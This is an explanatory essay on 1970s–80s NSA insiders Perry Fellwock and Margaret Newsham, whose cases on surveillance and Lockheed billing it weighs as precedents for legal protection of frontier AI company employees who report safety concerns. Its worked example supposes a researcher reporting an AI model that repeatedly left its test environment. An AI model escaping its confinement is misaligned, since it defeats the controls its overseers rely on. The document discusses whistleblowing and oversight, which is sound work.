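# NSA Insiders of the 1970s and 1980s as a Precedent for Protecting AI Company Employees Who Report Safety Concerns

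## The NSA, its contractors and today's AI companies

The National Security Agency (NSA) is the US agency that intercepts and decodes foreign communications. In the 1970s and 1980s, people who had worked on its projects made some of its activities public. Perry Fellwock gave a pseudonymous magazine interview in 1972, and Margaret Newsham's reports about the aerospace company Lockheed and an interception system called ECHELON followed in the 1980s. People who build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) at private companies can now be in a seemingly similar position, knowing of a danger that outsiders cannot see. It is not obvious that the older cases are a good argument for protecting these employees by law, partly because of who employed the people involved.

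### What the NSA did and how much outsiders knew

The NSA produces signals intelligence, which is information drawn from other people's radio, telephone, telegraph and radar signals. A listening post picks up a signal, analysts decode and translate what they can, and the agency passes the result to the armed forces, diplomats and the White House. The agency was founded in October 1952, when it replaced a body that had failed to unite the codebreakers of the Army, Navy and Air Force, according to the National Security Archive's *National Security Agency Releases History of Cold War Intelligence Activities* (2008). The Soviet Union was its main target, and in Vietnam most of the Army's big search-and-destroy missions relied on NSA intercepts.

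Some of the traffic the NSA read was American. *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (Johnson, 1998), a once-classified history from the agency's own history office, describes two programs whose legality was later questioned. Under Shamrock, cable companies supplied the NSA with international telegrams, so it didn't need its own listening posts to collect them. Minaret was a watch list that drew the agency into illegally using intelligence for domestic law enforcement. The officials who ran Minaret disguised where their reports came from. The history, as quoted by the National Security Archive, explains that they seemed to understand that the operation was "disreputable if not outright illegal."

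The NSA's existence was not strictly a secret by 1972. Its headquarters stood near a Maryland expressway, and the historian David Kahn had described the agency in *The Codebreakers*, sold openly since 1967. Morris (1972), in *A Lack of Intelligence*, mocked Fellwock's interview, arguing that the magazine could have got a fuller and more accurate account from Kahn. That summer the *National Observer* estimated that the agency had about 100,000 people and nearly $1 billion a year.

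Outsiders, even powerful ones, had no details they could check. Johnson reprints an exchange from a 1968 Senate hearing in which the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, said that certain evidence required a clearance above top secret. William Fulbright, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, replied that he had never heard of such a clearance. Until the mid-1970s, four congressional committees shared supervision of intelligence. They gave its budget a cursory look and asked no embarrassing questions about operations. The Senate set up a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House did so in 1977. Congress also strengthened the Freedom of Information Act in 1974, but for several years the NSA routinely refused every request made under it.

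The NSA also had no statutory charter, a law setting out what it could do. The Church Committee, the Senate inquiry of 1975 and 1976 into intelligence abuses, found that the agency worked only from executive directives. The agency's general counsel told the committee that no existing statute controlled or limited its signals intelligence. Drafts of a charter followed, but President Carter lost interest, and the old presidential memorandum stayed in force. An insider who thought the agency had gone too far in those years would therefore have had trouble naming a rule it had broken.

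Telepolis' *Inside Echelon* explains that insiders also had to personally accept a lifelong commitment to secrecy before they could learn how the agency and its foreign partners gathered signals. Staff then learned only what their own task required, and often repeated the procedure for each new project. A worker could therefore see something troubling clearly without knowing its context.

### Why companies staffed its projects

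Servicemen did most of the listening. Each of the three armed services had its own listening branch, which the NSA directed. Whether civilians should do this work instead had long been disputed. Howe's *A History of U.S. Civilians in Field Comint Operations, 1953-1960* sets out the questions that several official bodies studied in the 1950s, including "Whose civilians?", whether civilians could work alongside the military, and what to pay them.

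Private firms became involved by supplying equipment. By 1966 Lockheed was designing interception equipment for satellites in a laboratory at Stanford University. According to Johnson, when student protesters occupied the building, a Lockheed employee smuggled one of the devices out and took it to the company's own site. The students never really knew what they were picketing. In *They've got it taped*, the British journalist Duncan Campbell (1988) named Lockheed and Ford Aerospace as makers of signals intelligence computers, satellites and interception equipment for the NSA.

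The NSA's budgets may explain why employees of such firms also helped to run the equipment, though this is an inference. In the 1970s the agency lost people, facilities and money. Funding returned under President Reagan, but by Johnson's account much more of it went into highly sophisticated technical systems than into extra staff. That would have left the agency with a lot of new equipment and not many new people to look after it. The firm that built a system was the natural source of people who could install it, keep its software working and train others. Newsham's job is consistent with this explanation. She managed the software on more than a dozen computers at Menwith Hill, the NSA's station in Yorkshire, and for part of that time she did so while working elsewhere.

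This work put company staff close to the intercepted material. Campbell reported in 1988 that witnesses had told a congressional inquiry that even the manufacturers' test engineers could listen in on private citizens' conversations. If so, company technicians and government intelligence officers differed more in who employed them than in what they could hear.

A *contractor employee* is someone employed by a private company to do work that the government pays for, such as a Lockheed programmer on an NSA project. Contractor employees and the NSA civil servants who worked beside them both needed a *security clearance*, which is government permission to see classified information. If the government withdrew the programmer's clearance, she could not do the work, even if Lockheed wanted to keep her.

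A *frontier AI company* is one that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. (Statutes use narrower terms, with thresholds based on measures such as the computing power used to train a model.) Researchers at these companies resemble the Lockheed programmer in that a private firm hires, pays and can dismiss them. But they work mostly on products that their employer funds and sells, and most of the secrets belong to the employer too. Some of these firms also do government work, and researchers on that work resemble the programmer more closely.

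### Two errors about the NSA cases

Accounts of Fellwock and Newsham often conflate the two, so a definition of ECHELON is useful here. *GCHQ and Me* (Campbell, 2015) quotes one from a newsletter of the NSA's station at Yakima, in Washington State, which was among the files that the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked. In 1966 the NSA began a program to collect communications from satellites. One branch dealt with Soviet satellites, and the other, ECHELON, was for "the collection and processing of INTELSAT communications." Intelsat was the first commercial satellite network, and it carried ordinary international calls and messages, mostly between Western countries. There was far too much traffic for people to sort, so computers compared it with stored lists of keywords, which the agencies called Dictionaries, and picked out what matched. The press later extended the name ECHELON to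 the whole international network of listening posts.

Fellwock enlisted in the Air Force in 1966 and was assigned to the NSA, as even Morris, who thought little of him, correctly reported. He has been described, wrongly on both counts, as a contractor's employee who exposed ECHELON. In his interview he described interception on a global scale and said that the agency taped every telephone call crossing the Atlantic or the Pacific to or from the United States. He did not use the name ECHELON, and although the program may well have been running while he served, nothing he told the magazine identifies it. Campbell (1998), in *The discovery of global sigint networks*, complained that many later reporters had confused what Fellwock wrote about the "keyword" interception of telephone calls.

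The other error is calling Newsham a government official, when she had worked for private firms. Computerworld, reporting on the European Parliament's inquiry into the network, called her a former NSA programmer and counted her among "four former government intelligence officers." Campbell (2000), writing after she agreed to be named, said she worked for a contractor at Menwith Hill and later for Lockheed in California. He also wrote that the information about ECHELON in his 1988 article, the first published report on the system, came mainly from her.

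Newsham's employment resembles an AI company researcher's much more closely than a serviceman's does. Her employer had a commercial interest in keeping its contracts and could fire her. A serviceman cannot simply resign, and he answers to military law.

### Two senses of "precedent"

In law, a precedent is a court ruling that later courts must follow when the same question comes up. A federal appeals court's decision, for example, binds the trial courts beneath it. In ordinary speech, a precedent is an earlier case used as an analogy. If one city closed its main street to cars without ruining the shops, perhaps another city can too. Nobody has to follow an analogy, and it is persuasive to the extent that the two situations are alike in the ways that matter. One important difference can make it unconvincing.

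Newsham and a colleague sued Lockheed, and Judge Bryan's appeals court opinion in that suit is a precedent in the legal sense on the points it decided. Her experience as a whole is a precedent only in the looser sense, as is Fellwock's. His 1972 magazine interview doesn't require any judge to protect an AI researcher, but a legislator might still learn something from it about what insiders do when nobody in their organization will listen.

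### The terms of a whistleblowing case

Employment in the United States is *at-will* by default, which means an employer may dismiss a worker for any reason the law does not forbid, or for no reason. A manager may fire a designer because his manner irritates her, for example, and he has no claim unless a contract or a statute provides one. Whistleblower laws are exceptions, but each covers only the people and reports its text describes, so employees who report wrongdoing have no general protection against dismissal.

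A report is a *protected disclosure* if its subject, recipient and manner meet a statute's conditions, which makes it unlawful to punish the person for making it. Suppose a law protects contractor employees who report fraud to an agency's inspector general, the official who investigates waste and abuse there. An engineer who takes falsified time sheets to that official has made a protected disclosure. If she takes the same time sheets to a newspaper, she may well have no protection, even though her report is equally true.

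The *reporting channel* is whoever receives the report, such as a manager, an auditor, a regulator, a member of Congress or a journalist. The choice of channel often determines the outcome of the case. Fellwock went to a magazine. Newsham tried several channels, including a congressional committee.

*Retaliation* is harm done to a worker because of a report. Dismissal is the plainest form, but demotion, loss of a clearance and a lawsuit against the worker also count. The main difficulty is showing that the report caused the harm. If an engineer makes a report in March and loses her job in April, the company may have retaliated, or it may have closed her whole department for unrelated reasons.

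Most of these laws are easiest to use when somebody has broken a rule. Some also protect warnings of a *substantial and specific danger* to public health or safety, even where no law has been broken. For example, a technician at a waterworks might report that a worn valve is about to let sewage into the drinking water. No regulation covers that valve, but the danger is serious and she can say exactly what it is. A general remark that the waterworks is badly run would not be specific enough.

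The False Claims Act lets private individuals bring a *qui tam suit*, in which they sue on behalf of the United States for damages from those who file false claims for government money, as Judge Pregerson explained in another case against Lockheed. A successful plaintiff can receive between 10 and 30 percent of what the government recovers, according to Zuckerman Law's *False Claims Act*. In Newsham's qui tam suit, she and her colleague alleged that Lockheed had charged the government millions of dollars for excessive unproductive hours. Because these suits depend on false claims for government money, they are of little use to an employee reporting a danger that costs the Treasury nothing.

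Two kinds of contract can discourage employees from reporting safety concerns. A *non-disclosure agreement* forbids an employee to reveal the employer's confidential information, such as the design of an unreleased AI model. A *non-disparagement agreement* forbids criticism of the company, even criticism based on public information. A former researcher who has signed one may breach it by writing that her old employer's published safety report is careless.

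### A worked example

A researcher at a frontier AI company in the United States learns that one of its models has repeatedly left its test environment, the closed computer system meant to confine it. She tells a congressional office. She cannot name a law the company has broken, but she is worried about what the model might do next time. A month later, the company dismisses her.

These facts do not include the state she works in, what she signed when she joined, whether the company was testing the model under a government contract, or the reason it gave for dismissing her. Any of these could change the legal answer.

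## Perry Fellwock's pseudonymous interview of 1972

Unlike the researcher in that example, Perry Fellwock had no job to lose when he spoke, because he had left active duty nearly three years earlier. His case can help show whether a false name protects an insider and why a government might decide not to prosecute one, but it is no guide to dismissal.

### From a listening post to *Ramparts*

Fellwock grew up in Joplin, Missouri, and joined the Air Force at 20. According to Chen's *After 30 Years of Silence, the Original NSA Whistleblower Looks Back*, a profile written some forty years after the interview, he thought military service was inevitable and that the Air Force offered his best chance of avoiding combat. Three men approached him during training, and he later learned they worked for the NSA. In January 1967 he arrived at the agency's listening post near Istanbul, where he tracked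 the Soviet air force. About 25 operators copied Morse signals for him, and he compared the results with intelligence from other stations. He liked the work and told Chen he had really believed it was preventing a third world war.

He then volunteered for Vietnam, where he flew in aircraft that located enemy radio transmitters. The crew, other aircraft and ground stations each took a bearing on a signal, and the point where the bearings crossed became a target for artillery or B-52 bombers. One raid based on these bearings involved a sortie every hour for 36 hours. Fellwock told Chen that he visited the area a few weeks later, saw the bodies and began to feel guilty. After his plane crashed, he refused to fly again. He spent his last three months on the ground, sending reports to the bombers, and told *Ramparts* that he and other analysts had ended up directing them to mountain tops where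 nobody lived.

Chen writes that Fellwock reached Vietnam a few weeks before the Tet Offensive of early 1968, but the *New York Times* reported in 1972 that he served there from November 1968 to October 1969. The later date seems more likely, because he also described issuing alerts from Turkey about Soviet troops moving on Czechoslovakia in the summer of 1968. If so, *Ramparts* overstated his time in Turkey by putting it at more than two years.

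The Air Force released Fellwock from active duty on October 29, 1969. By his own account, he turned down both a civilian job at the NSA and a $10,000 bonus to join the CIA. He went back to college instead, and the shooting of student protesters at Kent State University in May 1970 drew him into the antiwar movement. The next year Daniel Ellsberg, a former defense analyst, gave newspapers the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Fellwock said the leak made him want to talk.

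Fellwock doesn't seem to have gone to a superior officer or a member of Congress first. He wrote an article, signed it "Winslow Peck" and mailed it to *Ramparts*, a left-wing magazine in Berkeley, California. Most of the staff could not follow the jargon. One who had worked in military intelligence understood it, panicked, and warned that they would go to jail if they printed the codes in it. The editors, Peter Collier and David Horowitz, met Fellwock, put him up in a hotel and recorded hours of questioning. *Ramparts* published the material in its August 1972 issue as an interview with an unnamed former analyst.

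### Two days as Winslow Peck

The *Times* put the story on its front page on July 16. On July 18 Fellwock read a statement to reporters under his real name.

The pseudonym was weak from the start, because Fellwock had often used it in the antiwar movement. He had also been arrested that April at a demonstration in San Diego, and the district attorney there knew that Fellwock and Peck were the same man. According to the *National Observer*, a reporter learned of the arrest and was able to identify him from it. The *Times* had also printed his home town, his age when he enlisted, the places where he had served and some of the dates, so the NSA would probably have needed only its own personnel records to identify him.

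Fellwock seems to have understood this. "I know the FBI knows who I am," he told the *Times*. He told the *Observer* he had wanted to spare his friends and relatives the publicity, so the pseudonym was meant to hide him from the press more than from the government. An employee on a small team at an AI company would face a similar difficulty, because the details that make an anonymous account believable also narrow down who could have given it.

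### What he got right and wrong

Much of what Fellwock said about the NSA's organization and methods held up. Senior intelligence officials who read transcripts for the *Times* rejected parts and confirmed others. One source with 30 years in intelligence said that Fellwock obviously knew the agency, but that no sergeant in his early twenties would know how the White House handled the NSA's reports. The historian David Kahn found "much new information that rings true to me." Fellwock also described how the NSA shared intelligence with its British, Canadian and Australian partners. Two years later he was a key source for a Canadian television series about this cooperation. Johnson conceded in the NSA's own history that the series laid it out "in sharp detail."

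Fellwock's claim that the NSA taped Americans' transoceanic telephone calls was partly right. He said that the agency erased most of the tapes after a few weeks and listened to only a sample. The Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans* later confirmed that the NSA had intercepted Americans' international communications without warrants, but the programs it described were more selective than the taping Fellwock described. The agency searched its intercepts for names on watch lists, and from 1970 to 1973 it monitored certain telephone circuits to South America for drug deals. It also received copies of millions of telegrams, of which analysts in later years reviewed about 150,000 a month.

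Fellwock's boldest claim, that the NSA could break every Soviet code, was almost certainly false. Kahn told the *Times* that the Soviet foreign ministry's best codes had been unbreakable since the 1930s, and that the NSA mostly solved the diplomatic codes of third-rank countries. Morris, the columnist who ridiculed Fellwock, made a similar point about computer-generated codes. The experts also disputed Fellwock's statement that American planes routinely flew over Soviet territory. They said the planes flew along the borders to provoke a reaction, and that satellites had replaced authorized overflights in the early 1960s.

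These errors mattered because his political argument depended on them. He said the NSA knew the position of every Soviet aircraft and missile submarine, and he agreed when the interviewer suggested that the United States was therefore much closer than anyone realized to being able to destroy Soviet forces in a first strike. But when pressed, he explained that he had never worked on submarines himself, but had sat beside analysts who did and had read a digest of intercepted traffic. He was much more reliable about his own work than about what he had picked up from people nearby.

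The interview's most famous passage, about the Soviet cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov, was gossip. Komarov died in April 1967 when his spacecraft's parachute failed. In Fellwock's version, the Soviet premier wept as he said goodbye over a video link, and Komarov begged for his life before a final scream. "We taped it and listened to it a couple of times afterward," Fellwock told *Ramparts*. Four decades later he told Chen that the story had been going around the station and that he was "picking up the buzz." The NSA did intercept Komarov's communications, according to Chen, but later analyses debunked the most dramatic details. Fellwock had labelled other stories in the interview as rumor, including one about saboteurs bringing down an American spy plane. He presented this one as something he had heard himself, which is harder to excuse.

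Fellwock came to blame the editors. He told Chen that he had wanted to publish a straightforward critique of the NSA and had thought the taped sessions were to gather facts for it. Instead *Ramparts* printed his casual asides. Collier denied misleading him, and said he could not imagine why Fellwock, who knew it was an interview, would think his words would stay out of the article. Some evidence supports each side. Fellwock was already uneasy in 1972, when he told the *Times* that one long passage was put together hurriedly while he was "extremely rattled." But he also saw the proofs before publication, was shocked by them, and kept quiet.

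### Official silence and no trial

Neither the NSA nor the CIA would comment. Morris attributed their silence to "yawning boredom" and predicted that nobody would bother Fellwock. The *Times* heard that senior NSA officials, including the director, were highly disturbed. Other intelligence sources told the paper that the interview contained nothing to endanger national security. Collier admitted that *Ramparts* had "nothing on paper" to support the claims.

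Fellwock had broken an oath of secrecy and said he was willing to go to jail. He told Chen that he would have welcomed a prosecution because it would have drawn more attention to what the government was doing, but he was never prosecuted. Before publication, Ellsberg's defense lawyers had told the editors that the government would not go after them in public and risk exposing more secrets. Prosecutors would presumably have needed witnesses to testify about which of Fellwock's statements were both true and secret. As long as no official did this, the Soviet Union had to guess which parts to believe. His exaggerations may have helped him by making the guessing harder.

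*More on Global SIGINT* (Young, 1998) relays another explanation from *The Puzzle Palace*, James Bamford's book about the NSA, that the agency chose not to prosecute because it hoped nobody would believe such astonishing claims. Both explanations may be true. In either case, Fellwock escaped prosecution because a trial did not suit the government, and he had no legal right that would have protected him if it had changed its mind. The government did prosecute Ellsberg, who had copied thousands of pages of documents.

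### What the interview cost him

The best-documented consequence is that the NSA put Fellwock on its own watch list. According to Johnson, other agencies supplied nearly all of the more than 1,600 names on the list. The NSA added only thirteen, most of them employees who were acknowledged spies. One of the thirteen was Fellwock, whom Johnson calls "Percy," which suggests that the agency was not indifferent to him. Johnson does not date the entry or describe any messages collected because of it.

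Other surveillance is harder to establish. The *Ramparts* staff noticed an unfamiliar reporter at the press conference who was eager to know whether Fellwock had classified documents, and Fellwock came to suspect that such people were from the CIA. For years he assumed that somebody in the next restaurant booth was following him. He had some grounds for suspicion. Chen cites a book reporting that the CIA assigned twelve men to undermine *Ramparts* in the late 1960s. But nobody has shown that any particular stranger was an agent. Fellwock left politics around 1980 and worked in computing for large banks, apparently without anyone holding his past against him.

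### CounterSpy and the killing of Richard Welch

Later in 1972 Fellwock and another antiwar activist, Tim Butz, who had served in Air Force intelligence, set up a group to investigate the intelligence agencies. The group published a magazine, *CounterSpy*, and tipped off the *Washington Post* that President Nixon's reelection committee had paid students to spy on antiwar protests. The novelist Norman Mailer helped the group raise money.

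In its Winter 1975 issue, *CounterSpy* printed the names of 225 CIA station chiefs working under diplomatic cover. The staff had found them by comparing lists of embassy employees with a State Department register and looking for odd gaps in their careers. The magazine listed Richard Welch in Lima, but he had moved to Athens, where a Greek Marxist group murdered him that December. President Ford's spokesman said the magazine was partly responsible.

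The charge was probably unfair. Chen found no evidence that the killers had read the magazine. An Athens newspaper had identified Welch weeks earlier, and he lived in a house widely known as the CIA chief's. Even so, Mailer was horrified to see his name linked to the killing, liberal supporters drifted away, and *CounterSpy*, already short of money and split by internal quarrels, closed within months. In 1982 Congress passed the Intelligence Identities Protection Act, which made it a crime to reveal covert agents' identities with the intent to harm American intelligence. The public was much less forgiving of the list, which exposed individuals to danger, than of the interview, which had described what an agency did.

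### Whether he caused the Senate inquiry

Collier told the *Observer* that he hoped the interview would prompt a congressional investigation of the NSA. The Church Committee began one in 1975, but the account of the lawyer who did much of the work suggests that Fellwock did not cause it.

When Snider began investigating the NSA as the Church Committee's counsel, he had not heard of a front-page story about the agency from less than three years before. In *Recollections of the Church Committee's Investigation of NSA*, he mistakenly recalls that there had been "no press exposés about NSA" at that point. He asked the Congressional Research Service for everything on the public record about the agency, and it sent him one paragraph from a government manual and an inaccurate article from *Rolling Stone*. Retired employees complained to him about parking spaces.

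The breakthrough came in May 1975, when the Rockefeller Commission, a presidential inquiry into the CIA, gave the committee a copy of the "family jewels," a record of possible abuses compiled by CIA employees. Two entries mentioned the NSA. One concerned a New York office where the agency copied telegrams, and the other concerned a CIA request that the NSA monitor antiwar activists. In August a leak to the *Times* persuaded the NSA to explain itself. The NSA's *Time of Investigations Part 1* likewise traces the Senate's wider investigation to a newspaper article about the CIA. When Frank Church opened the NSA hearings that October, he said one had to search "far and wide" for anyone who had heard of the agency, according to the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities*. Fellwock may have contributed to a general distrust of intelligence agencies, but there is no sign that he started this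 inquiry.

The inquiry also exposed private companies. Three telegraph firms had supplied the NSA with messages, and Snider recommended keeping their names secret. He believed they had acted out of patriotism, and feared that exposure would discourage others from helping. President Ford objected to publishing the report, but the committee overruled him and named RCA Global, ITT World Communications and Western Union International. The companies looked less innocent months later, when documents surfaced showing that they had repeatedly sought assurances in the 1940s that nobody would prosecute them.

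Another insider, Bamford, did help the committee directly. As a naval reservist, he had visited an NSA listening post in Puerto Rico in October 1974 and heard an operator listening to Americans. He recalled in The Intercept that he telephoned the committee in July 1975, after learning that the NSA claimed to have stopped all such operations well before his visit. The senators let him testify in private and kept his name confidential. Staff members then flew to Puerto Rico and found that the eavesdropping had continued. Bamford's arrangement had an advantage over Fellwock's pseudonym because it hid his identity from the public but not from the people who could check his story.

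### The British case and the NSA's own legal jeopardy

Fellwock's influence is clearer in Britain. Early in 1976 he went to London, where the journalist Duncan Campbell interviewed him at length. That June, Campbell and an American colleague, Mark Hosenball, published "The Eavesdroppers", the first full description of GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, in the magazine *Time Out*. In an account that Young circulated, Campbell explained that the article broke no secrecy law because he had relied on technical publications and telephone directories, and because British law did not cover what an American like Fellwock told him.

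The government deported Hosenball as a threat to national security. Chen writes that it deported Fellwock too, although Campbell does not mention this. Seven months later the authorities arrested Campbell and another reporter, Crispin Aubrey, who had talked to John Berry, a former British signals operator. The press called it the "ABC" case, after the three men's initials. Campbell faced up to 30 years in prison on charges that included two counts of espionage, but by his account the prosecution failed in court in October 1978.

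The U.S. Justice Department considered prosecuting the eavesdroppers. Bamford obtained the department's file, which included a draft summary from March 1977 covering 23 categories of questionable surveillance. The time limit for prosecution had passed for five categories, and prosecution had no prospect of success for seven others. The rest remained open, and the investigators wrote that the NSA's watch list raised "prima facie questions of criminality," meaning that it looked criminal on its face.

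They still doubted that a prosecution was practical. They expected officials to blame their superiors, other agencies and the dead, and defense lawyers to call many former officials to show that the orders had come from above. The NSA's secret charter also exempted it from general restrictions on surveillance unless an order expressly named it. No NSA official stood trial. In 1981 the government demanded the file back from Bamford and suggested it might use the espionage law against him. He refused and published his book unchanged the following year.

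## Margaret Newsham's reports about Lockheed and ECHELON

Unlike Perry Fellwock, Margaret Newsham had documents to support her story. In November 1987 the Center for Investigative Reporting invited Duncan Campbell to San Francisco, and on that trip he met Newsham on her porch in Sunnyvale, California. Campbell recalled in 2015 that she handed him some of the plans for ECHELON there. She had managed the computers for ECHELON, a system for selecting satellite communications.

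Besides her complaint about surveillance, Newsham said that Lockheed billed the government for people who were doing no work, and this second dispute occupied her for much longer. Lockheed dismissed her in 1984, and she took her evidence about surveillance to Congress in 1988. These dates count against the common story that Lockheed fired her for exposing ECHELON, which merges the two complaints.

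### Idle workers and a senator's telephone call

The billing complaint concerned Lockheed's plant in Sunnyvale. According to the Ninth Circuit's 1999 ruling in her suit, *United States ex rel. Newsham v. Lockheed Missiles & Space Company*, Newsham worked there as an analyst from 1981 until her discharge in 1984. Her co-plaintiff, Martin Bloem, was a technician there from 1979 until he left voluntarily in 1988. Lockheed had "cost-reimbursable" contracts with defense and intelligence agencies, under which the government repaid the company's costs and added a sum for profit. A company paid this way has little reason to worry about idle staff, because its customer is paying for them.

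Newsham and Bloem alleged that Lockheed charged these contracts for time that employees spent on personal business. In one case, they said, a manager had employees build a complete airplane for his own use. They also objected to the billing of "icebox" workers, named for the secured area where Lockheed put them while they waited for the government to give them special access to secret projects. Some waiting was unavoidable, and a company could honestly keep such people on its payroll, but Newsham and Bloem alleged that Lockheed fraudulently billed their unproductive hours as contract labor.

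Nobody has established how much money was at stake. The appeals court referred to millions of dollars in alleged false claims. *Spysat (Vortex??) mischarging suit blocked* (Thomson, 1996) reproduces parts of a *Washington Post* article that put the alleged overcharging at up to $500 million. By 1999, a Danish newspaper was giving a figure of about $1.4 billion. Lockheed denied the allegations.

Newsham's surveillance complaint came from an earlier job at Menwith Hill in Yorkshire. Two *San Jose Mercury News* articles from July 1988, which Thomson also reproduced, reported that Ford Aerospace held the NSA contract when Newsham began working on it in 1977, and that Ford helped to manage the base. She was therefore probably a Ford employee in 1978 or 1979, when she overheard the telephone call that troubled her. Her lawsuit also concerned a different secret project, called P285, whereas Lockheed's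 code for the expansion of ECHELON was P415.

In a 1999 interview with the Danish newspaper Ekstra Bladet, Newsham said that a translator at Menwith Hill had asked whether she would like to listen to a conversation from an office in a US Senate building. She heard a Southern accent that seemed familiar and asked who it was. The translator told her it was Strom Thurmond, the Republican senator from South Carolina. She gave much the same account in 60 Minutes' *ECHELON* (2000), an American television report. Neither interview names the translator. In Campbell's 2015 version, however, she recognized Thurmond's voice herself.

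Even if the speaker was Thurmond, the NSA might have been targeting the person at the other end of the call, since the *Mercury News* reported that her allegation concerned overseas calls originating in the United States. Porter Goss, who chaired the House intelligence committee in 2000, told *60 Minutes* that the agency could certainly have overheard a politician, but he thought the important question was what it did next.

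Newsham believed the problem extended beyond one call. Campbell (1988) reported that the system's plans were said to show that its designers had intended from the start to make it possible to target American politicians. People involved with ECHELON had also told Congress that there were no formal controls over whom it could target, and Campbell had heard that junior staff could enter names without anyone checking their authority. This would have made abuse easy, but it doesn't show that anyone had entered Thurmond's name.

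Newsham took her complaints to different recipients, with some overlap.

| Recipient | Date | Billing | Surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Contract Audit Agency | March 1984 | Yes | No sign of it in the appeals court's account |
| Federal court in California | January 1988 onward | Yes | No |
| House intelligence committee | Early 1988 | Yes | Yes |
| Journalists | 1988 | Yes | Yes |

Contract auditors could examine the invoices in Newsham's billing complaint, and a court could award damages if they were false. But a lawsuit about invoices gave judges no reason to rule on whom the NSA could listen to, so her surveillance complaint depended on a congressional committee that worked largely in secret.

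### What the auditors did with her report

In March 1984 Newsham and her attorney contacted the Defense Contract Audit Agency, the Pentagon body that checks whether contractors comply with their contracts. She told its agents what she had observed, but she couldn't explain how Lockheed billed the time or what instructions it gave employees about recording their hours. Insiders often have this limitation, because an analyst who can see that the people around her are idle is still unlikely to see the invoices.

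The auditors responded with several audits that year, including one of the icebox. They found some billing discrepancies and recommended adjustments and a reduction in unproductive time. But they did not investigate Lockheed's timekeeping, its accounting for time charges or its practice of charging for unproductive activities, which were central to her allegation. Newsham and Bloem later alleged that Lockheed had given the auditors false information. The audits therefore neither cleared the company nor established fraud.

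### The suit against Lockheed

Newsham and Bloem filed their qui tam suit on the government's behalf on January 8, 1988. The False Claims Act required them to file under seal, so the complaint was secret at first, even from Lockheed. The court unsealed it that July. In February 1989 the government declined to join the case, which left the two to pursue it through their own lawyers. Its refusal is weak evidence about the merits, because the Act does not require the government to join even a well-supported suit.

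Lockheed first tried to end the case by arguing that suits of this kind were unconstitutional. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that argument in *U.S. ex rel. Newsham v. Lockheed* (1989). On June 17, 1991, the company answered the complaint and brought four counterclaims under California law, accusing Newsham and Bloem of breaching duties of loyalty, contractual and statutory duties, and an implied promise of good faith.

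The district court dismissed the counterclaims that December, reasoning that they would deter genuine informers and let wrongdoers retaliate against whistleblowers. It reinstated them in July 1994 because the Ninth Circuit had since ruled, in a case against General Dynamics, that a company in Lockheed's position could seek damages on claims that did not depend on whether it had committed the fraud. In August 1995 the district court dismissed them again. Newsham and Bloem had faced the counterclaims for about a year and a half in all. They asked for their legal fees under a California law against suits meant to silence speakers. The Ninth Circuit later held that this law could apply in federal court.

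In February 1996, John Deutch, the director of the CIA, and John White, the deputy defense secretary, asked the judge to withhold 24 key documents from the plaintiffs. According to the *Post* article, officials said the documents contained code names, budgets, technical specifications and the names of subcontractors on the country's most secret spy satellite programs. Deutch argued that an adversary could fit such details together like a jigsaw puzzle. The case was on hold while the judge considered the request.

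Thomson, who posted the article to an internet newsgroup about space policy, thought it reasonable to keep technical specifications and vulnerabilities secret. He could not see how an enemy would use a code name or a subcontractor's identity to do grave damage. But his own research rather supported Deutch's point. He searched old newspapers, compared Newsham's employers and dates with her posting to England, and guessed that the satellite was one called Vortex. Nobody confirmed this, but it was plausible. Campbell wrote in 2000 that Newsham had helped to set up the Menwith Hill ground system that processed signals from the Vortex series.

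It is unclear whether the judge granted the request. The Ninth Circuit did not discuss it in 1999, and the case had by then failed for an unrelated reason. But the request exposed a serious weakness in her position, because she was suing on the government's behalf while two government agencies wanted to keep evidence from her.

In 1997 the Supreme Court ruled, in another case, that a 1986 amendment to the False Claims Act did not apply to earlier conduct. Lockheed then asked the district court to dismiss Newsham's suit under the pre-1986 version of the act. A week before the hearing, she and Bloem asked to add new claims, including the one about false information given to the auditors. On July 31, 1997, the judge refused and dismissed the whole case. Lockheed then tried to recover its legal costs from Newsham and Bloem. The judge denied the request, partly because he had not decided whether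 the allegations were true and partly because paying would have caused them severe hardship.

### How one report both sank and saved her claims

The older version of the Act required courts to dismiss private suits that relied on information the government already had. Congress had introduced restrictions of this kind in 1943, after people began copying criminal indictments into their own lawsuits to get a share of the money. But the rule also blocked suits by people who had given the government the information themselves.

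Newsham was in this situation because she had told the auditors in 1984, so the government already knew when she sued in 1988. She could reply that she had told them very little about the billing itself, but the Ninth Circuit held that the government did not need every detail of the later suit. It needed more than rumors, and enough information to investigate and decide whether to prosecute. Her report met this standard because the auditors had based several audits on it. Bloem had taken no part in the 1984 meeting, but his claims failed too because both sides agreed that his allegations were indistinguishable from hers.

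To keep the right to sue, an employee therefore had to go to court before saying anything to the auditors, so the rule penalized what most people would consider the responsible course. Congress eventually recognized that the restriction had removed most of the financial incentive to report fraud, and changed the rule on October 27, 1986. The same amendments gave whistleblowers a remedy for retaliation, but they came two years too late for Newsham.

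Under the new version, people could sue over something the government already knew as long as it wasn't public. Even if it was public, they could sue as an "original source" if they had direct knowledge of the facts and had volunteered them to the government before suing. Newsham's conversation with the auditors, which would have barred her suit under the old rule, now counted in her favor. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit revived the claims that Lockheed had continued to overcharge after the amendment took effect, and sent them back to the district court. It upheld the dismissal of the claims about earlier overcharging.

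Whether a bill could be included in the lawsuit depended on when Lockheed had sent it. This was awkward for Newsham because she had worked at the company only during the period she could no longer sue over. Bloem was still at the plant for the first part of the later period.

The suit was still going in November 1999, when *I sold my life to Big Brother* (Elkjaer and Seeberg, 1999) valued her lawyer's work on it at about $20 million. Readily available records show no trial or settlement of the revived claims, so the outcome is unclear. The same is true of a separate suit for wrongful dismissal that Newsham said she had brought against Lockheed.

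### Why Lockheed dismissed her

Sources give different reasons for her dismissal. Campbell wrote in 1988 that Lockheed fired her after she complained about corruption and sexual harassment. Lockheed, which she was accusing of billing for idle hours, said she had been a poor timekeeper. In 1999 Newsham told *Ekstra Bladet* that she had refused to work on a project because she thought it could harm the US government. According to the newspaper, the NSA then made sure Lockheed fired her, but the article gives no evidence of the agency's involvement.

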